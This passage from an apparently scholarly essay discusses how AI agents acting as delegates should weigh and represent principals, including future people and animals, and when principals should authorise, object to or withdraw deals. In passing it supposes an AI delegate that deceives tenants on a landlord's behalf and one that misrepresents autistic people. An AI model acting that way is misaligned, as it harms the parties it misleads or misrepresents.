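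The philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that representing everyone affected by a decision would mean including almost everybody, because who is affected depends on which options are open and which one wins. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey proposed in 2010 that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stakes in it. This keeps out people with trivial interests, but it requires the comparisons between people that Nash's rule avoids, and it gives everyone a reason to exaggerate their stakes.

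Bargaining weights matter more when delegates are cheap. If each delegate has equal weight under Nash's rule, a party that sends three delegates to divide a fund with a party that sends one would get three quarters of it, assuming both value money in proportion to its amount. The cost of human negotiators discourages this, but anyone can cheaply start more copies of an AI agent. Weights therefore have to be assigned to principals rather than to delegates, and someone has to verify who the principals are.

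Some of those affected cannot instruct a delegate. Courts appoint guardians to speak for children in some cases, and a child old enough to talk can correct the guardian. Animals give weaker evidence of what they want, such as when hens push through heavy doors to reach a nest. Future people give no evidence, and today's choices partly determine who they will be and what they will want, so no one can measure how accurately a delegate represents them.

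The number of future people is also a problem. If ten billion people are alive now and a hundred billion will live later, Nash's rule with equal weight for each person would give future people 91 per cent of any resource that everyone values in proportion to its amount. Giving them one seat among many would be arbitrary. Existing institutions mostly avoid the question by giving a spokesperson limited powers. Since 2016, Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner who can review public bodies' decisions and make recommendations but cannot block them.

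Spokespeople can also have their own agenda. Wang and colleagues mention that autistic people wanted less stigma and better accommodation, while the relatives and carers who spoke for them pressed for medical treatment. An AI delegate that had learned mostly from what relatives write could misrepresent autistic people in the same way in thousands of cases.

### Alignment as fair treatment of claims

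In *A matter of principle?* (2025), Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling ask what an AI system owes to the different people it affects, and the subtitle describes alignment as "the fair treatment of claims". They reject the idea that a system is aligned if it does what its user intends, as well as the common formula that it should be helpful, honest and harmless. They argue that neither standard gives enough guidance when a decision affects several parties, or a justification that people with different values could accept. They propose aligning AI systems with principles that result from a fair process. On this view, a landlord's AI delegate that follows every instruction while deceiving the tenants is misaligned.

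LaCroix objects that agreeing on a process leaves other problems unsolved. Developers may turn good principles into a poor training target, and outsiders may be unable to check the result. These problems suggest that a fair process is not enough, but they are not reasons to avoid using one to choose the principles. His more damaging objection is that power, expertise and information are unequal, so some people will influence any real process more than others. People also disagree about which processes are fair, for example whether everyone should have an equal say or those with more at stake should have more, and somebody must decide who may take part before the process can begin. The participants could review that decision later, but the people it excluded would still be absent.

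LaCroix holds that alignment is always relative to particular principals and a matter of degree, so he thinks it is a mistake to speak of solving it once and for all. He also predicts that alignment becomes harder as systems become more general and serve more varied people, but this is a structural claim that he has not tested.

People can accept a common outcome without sharing preferences, as Victoria and Paul did when they traded a vegetarian diet for a donation. LaCroix is therefore too quick to argue that as the number of principals grows, the preferences they all share shrink until nothing specific remains to align with. A deeper difficulty is that treating alignment as relative to each principal shows who has a complaint but not whose complaint is justified. A system that helps an owner control slaves is aligned for the owner and misaligned for the slaves, but we also need to judge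 between them. LaCroix wants institutions in which affected people can contest such decisions. Those institutions would still need a standard for judging complaints, and Gabriel and Keeling's test of whether a principle came from a fair process is one candidate.

### Permission, objection and withdrawal

A delegate that could predict its principal perfectly would still need the principal's authorisation, just as a pollster who knows how a woman will vote may not cast her vote. Authorisation lets a delegate bind its principal, which hypothetical consent cannot do, and so gives the other side a reason to rely on the deal. It also lets the principal set limits, such as a maximum price or a subject the delegate may not negotiate.

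Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967) similarly distinguishes between resembling the people represented, having their authority to act, and having to answer to them afterwards. A digital twin may resemble the person it represents, but it doesn't have that person's authority to act and doesn't have to answer to them.

Letting people object to a delegate's choices catches mistakes that it can make even when it models their tastes well. In Project Deal, one employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. The agent had judged his taste exactly, and a single question would have prevented the purchase. Anthropic says it does not recommend deploying agents this way, without human approval. Taking part in a discussion can also change what people want. Group members who used the Habermas Machine moved closer together in their views after reading and criticising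 statements, and a delegate built from their earlier answers would have to guess at such a change. Even if it guessed correctly, the person it represented would not have done the reasoning and might not stand by the result.

People need information about other deals to judge whether to object to their own. The seller who got $38 for a bike had no reason to complain until someone revealed that another agent had got $65. A duty to show principals the prices of comparable deals would probably help them more than a duty to get their approval. Approving every small deal would also take up the time that delegates are meant to save, so it makes sense to ask for approval only above a certain price or when a decision is hard to reverse.

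The right to withdraw protects people whose delegate gets worse or whose own views change. But if principals could also cancel finished deals, they could accept an offer, wait for a better one and then back out, so other parties would offer less. It would be fairer to let principals dismiss their delegate at any time and to give both sides the same short period to reject a deal. Principals could still use this arrangement tactically. Thomas Schelling pointed out in the 1950s that negotiators can gain from having limited authority, because a delegate who isn't authorized to pay more than $50 has a convincing reason to refuse to pay $60.

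The rights to challenge and replace a delegate are weaker for groups. A union member can vote against the negotiators or leave, but a resident who rejects her district's delegate still has to live with the district's agreement. Children can hold a guardian to account when they grow up, if the damage is not permanent by then. Animals and future people can never dismiss a delegate, so someone else who does not gain from the deal needs the power to challenge and replace theirs.
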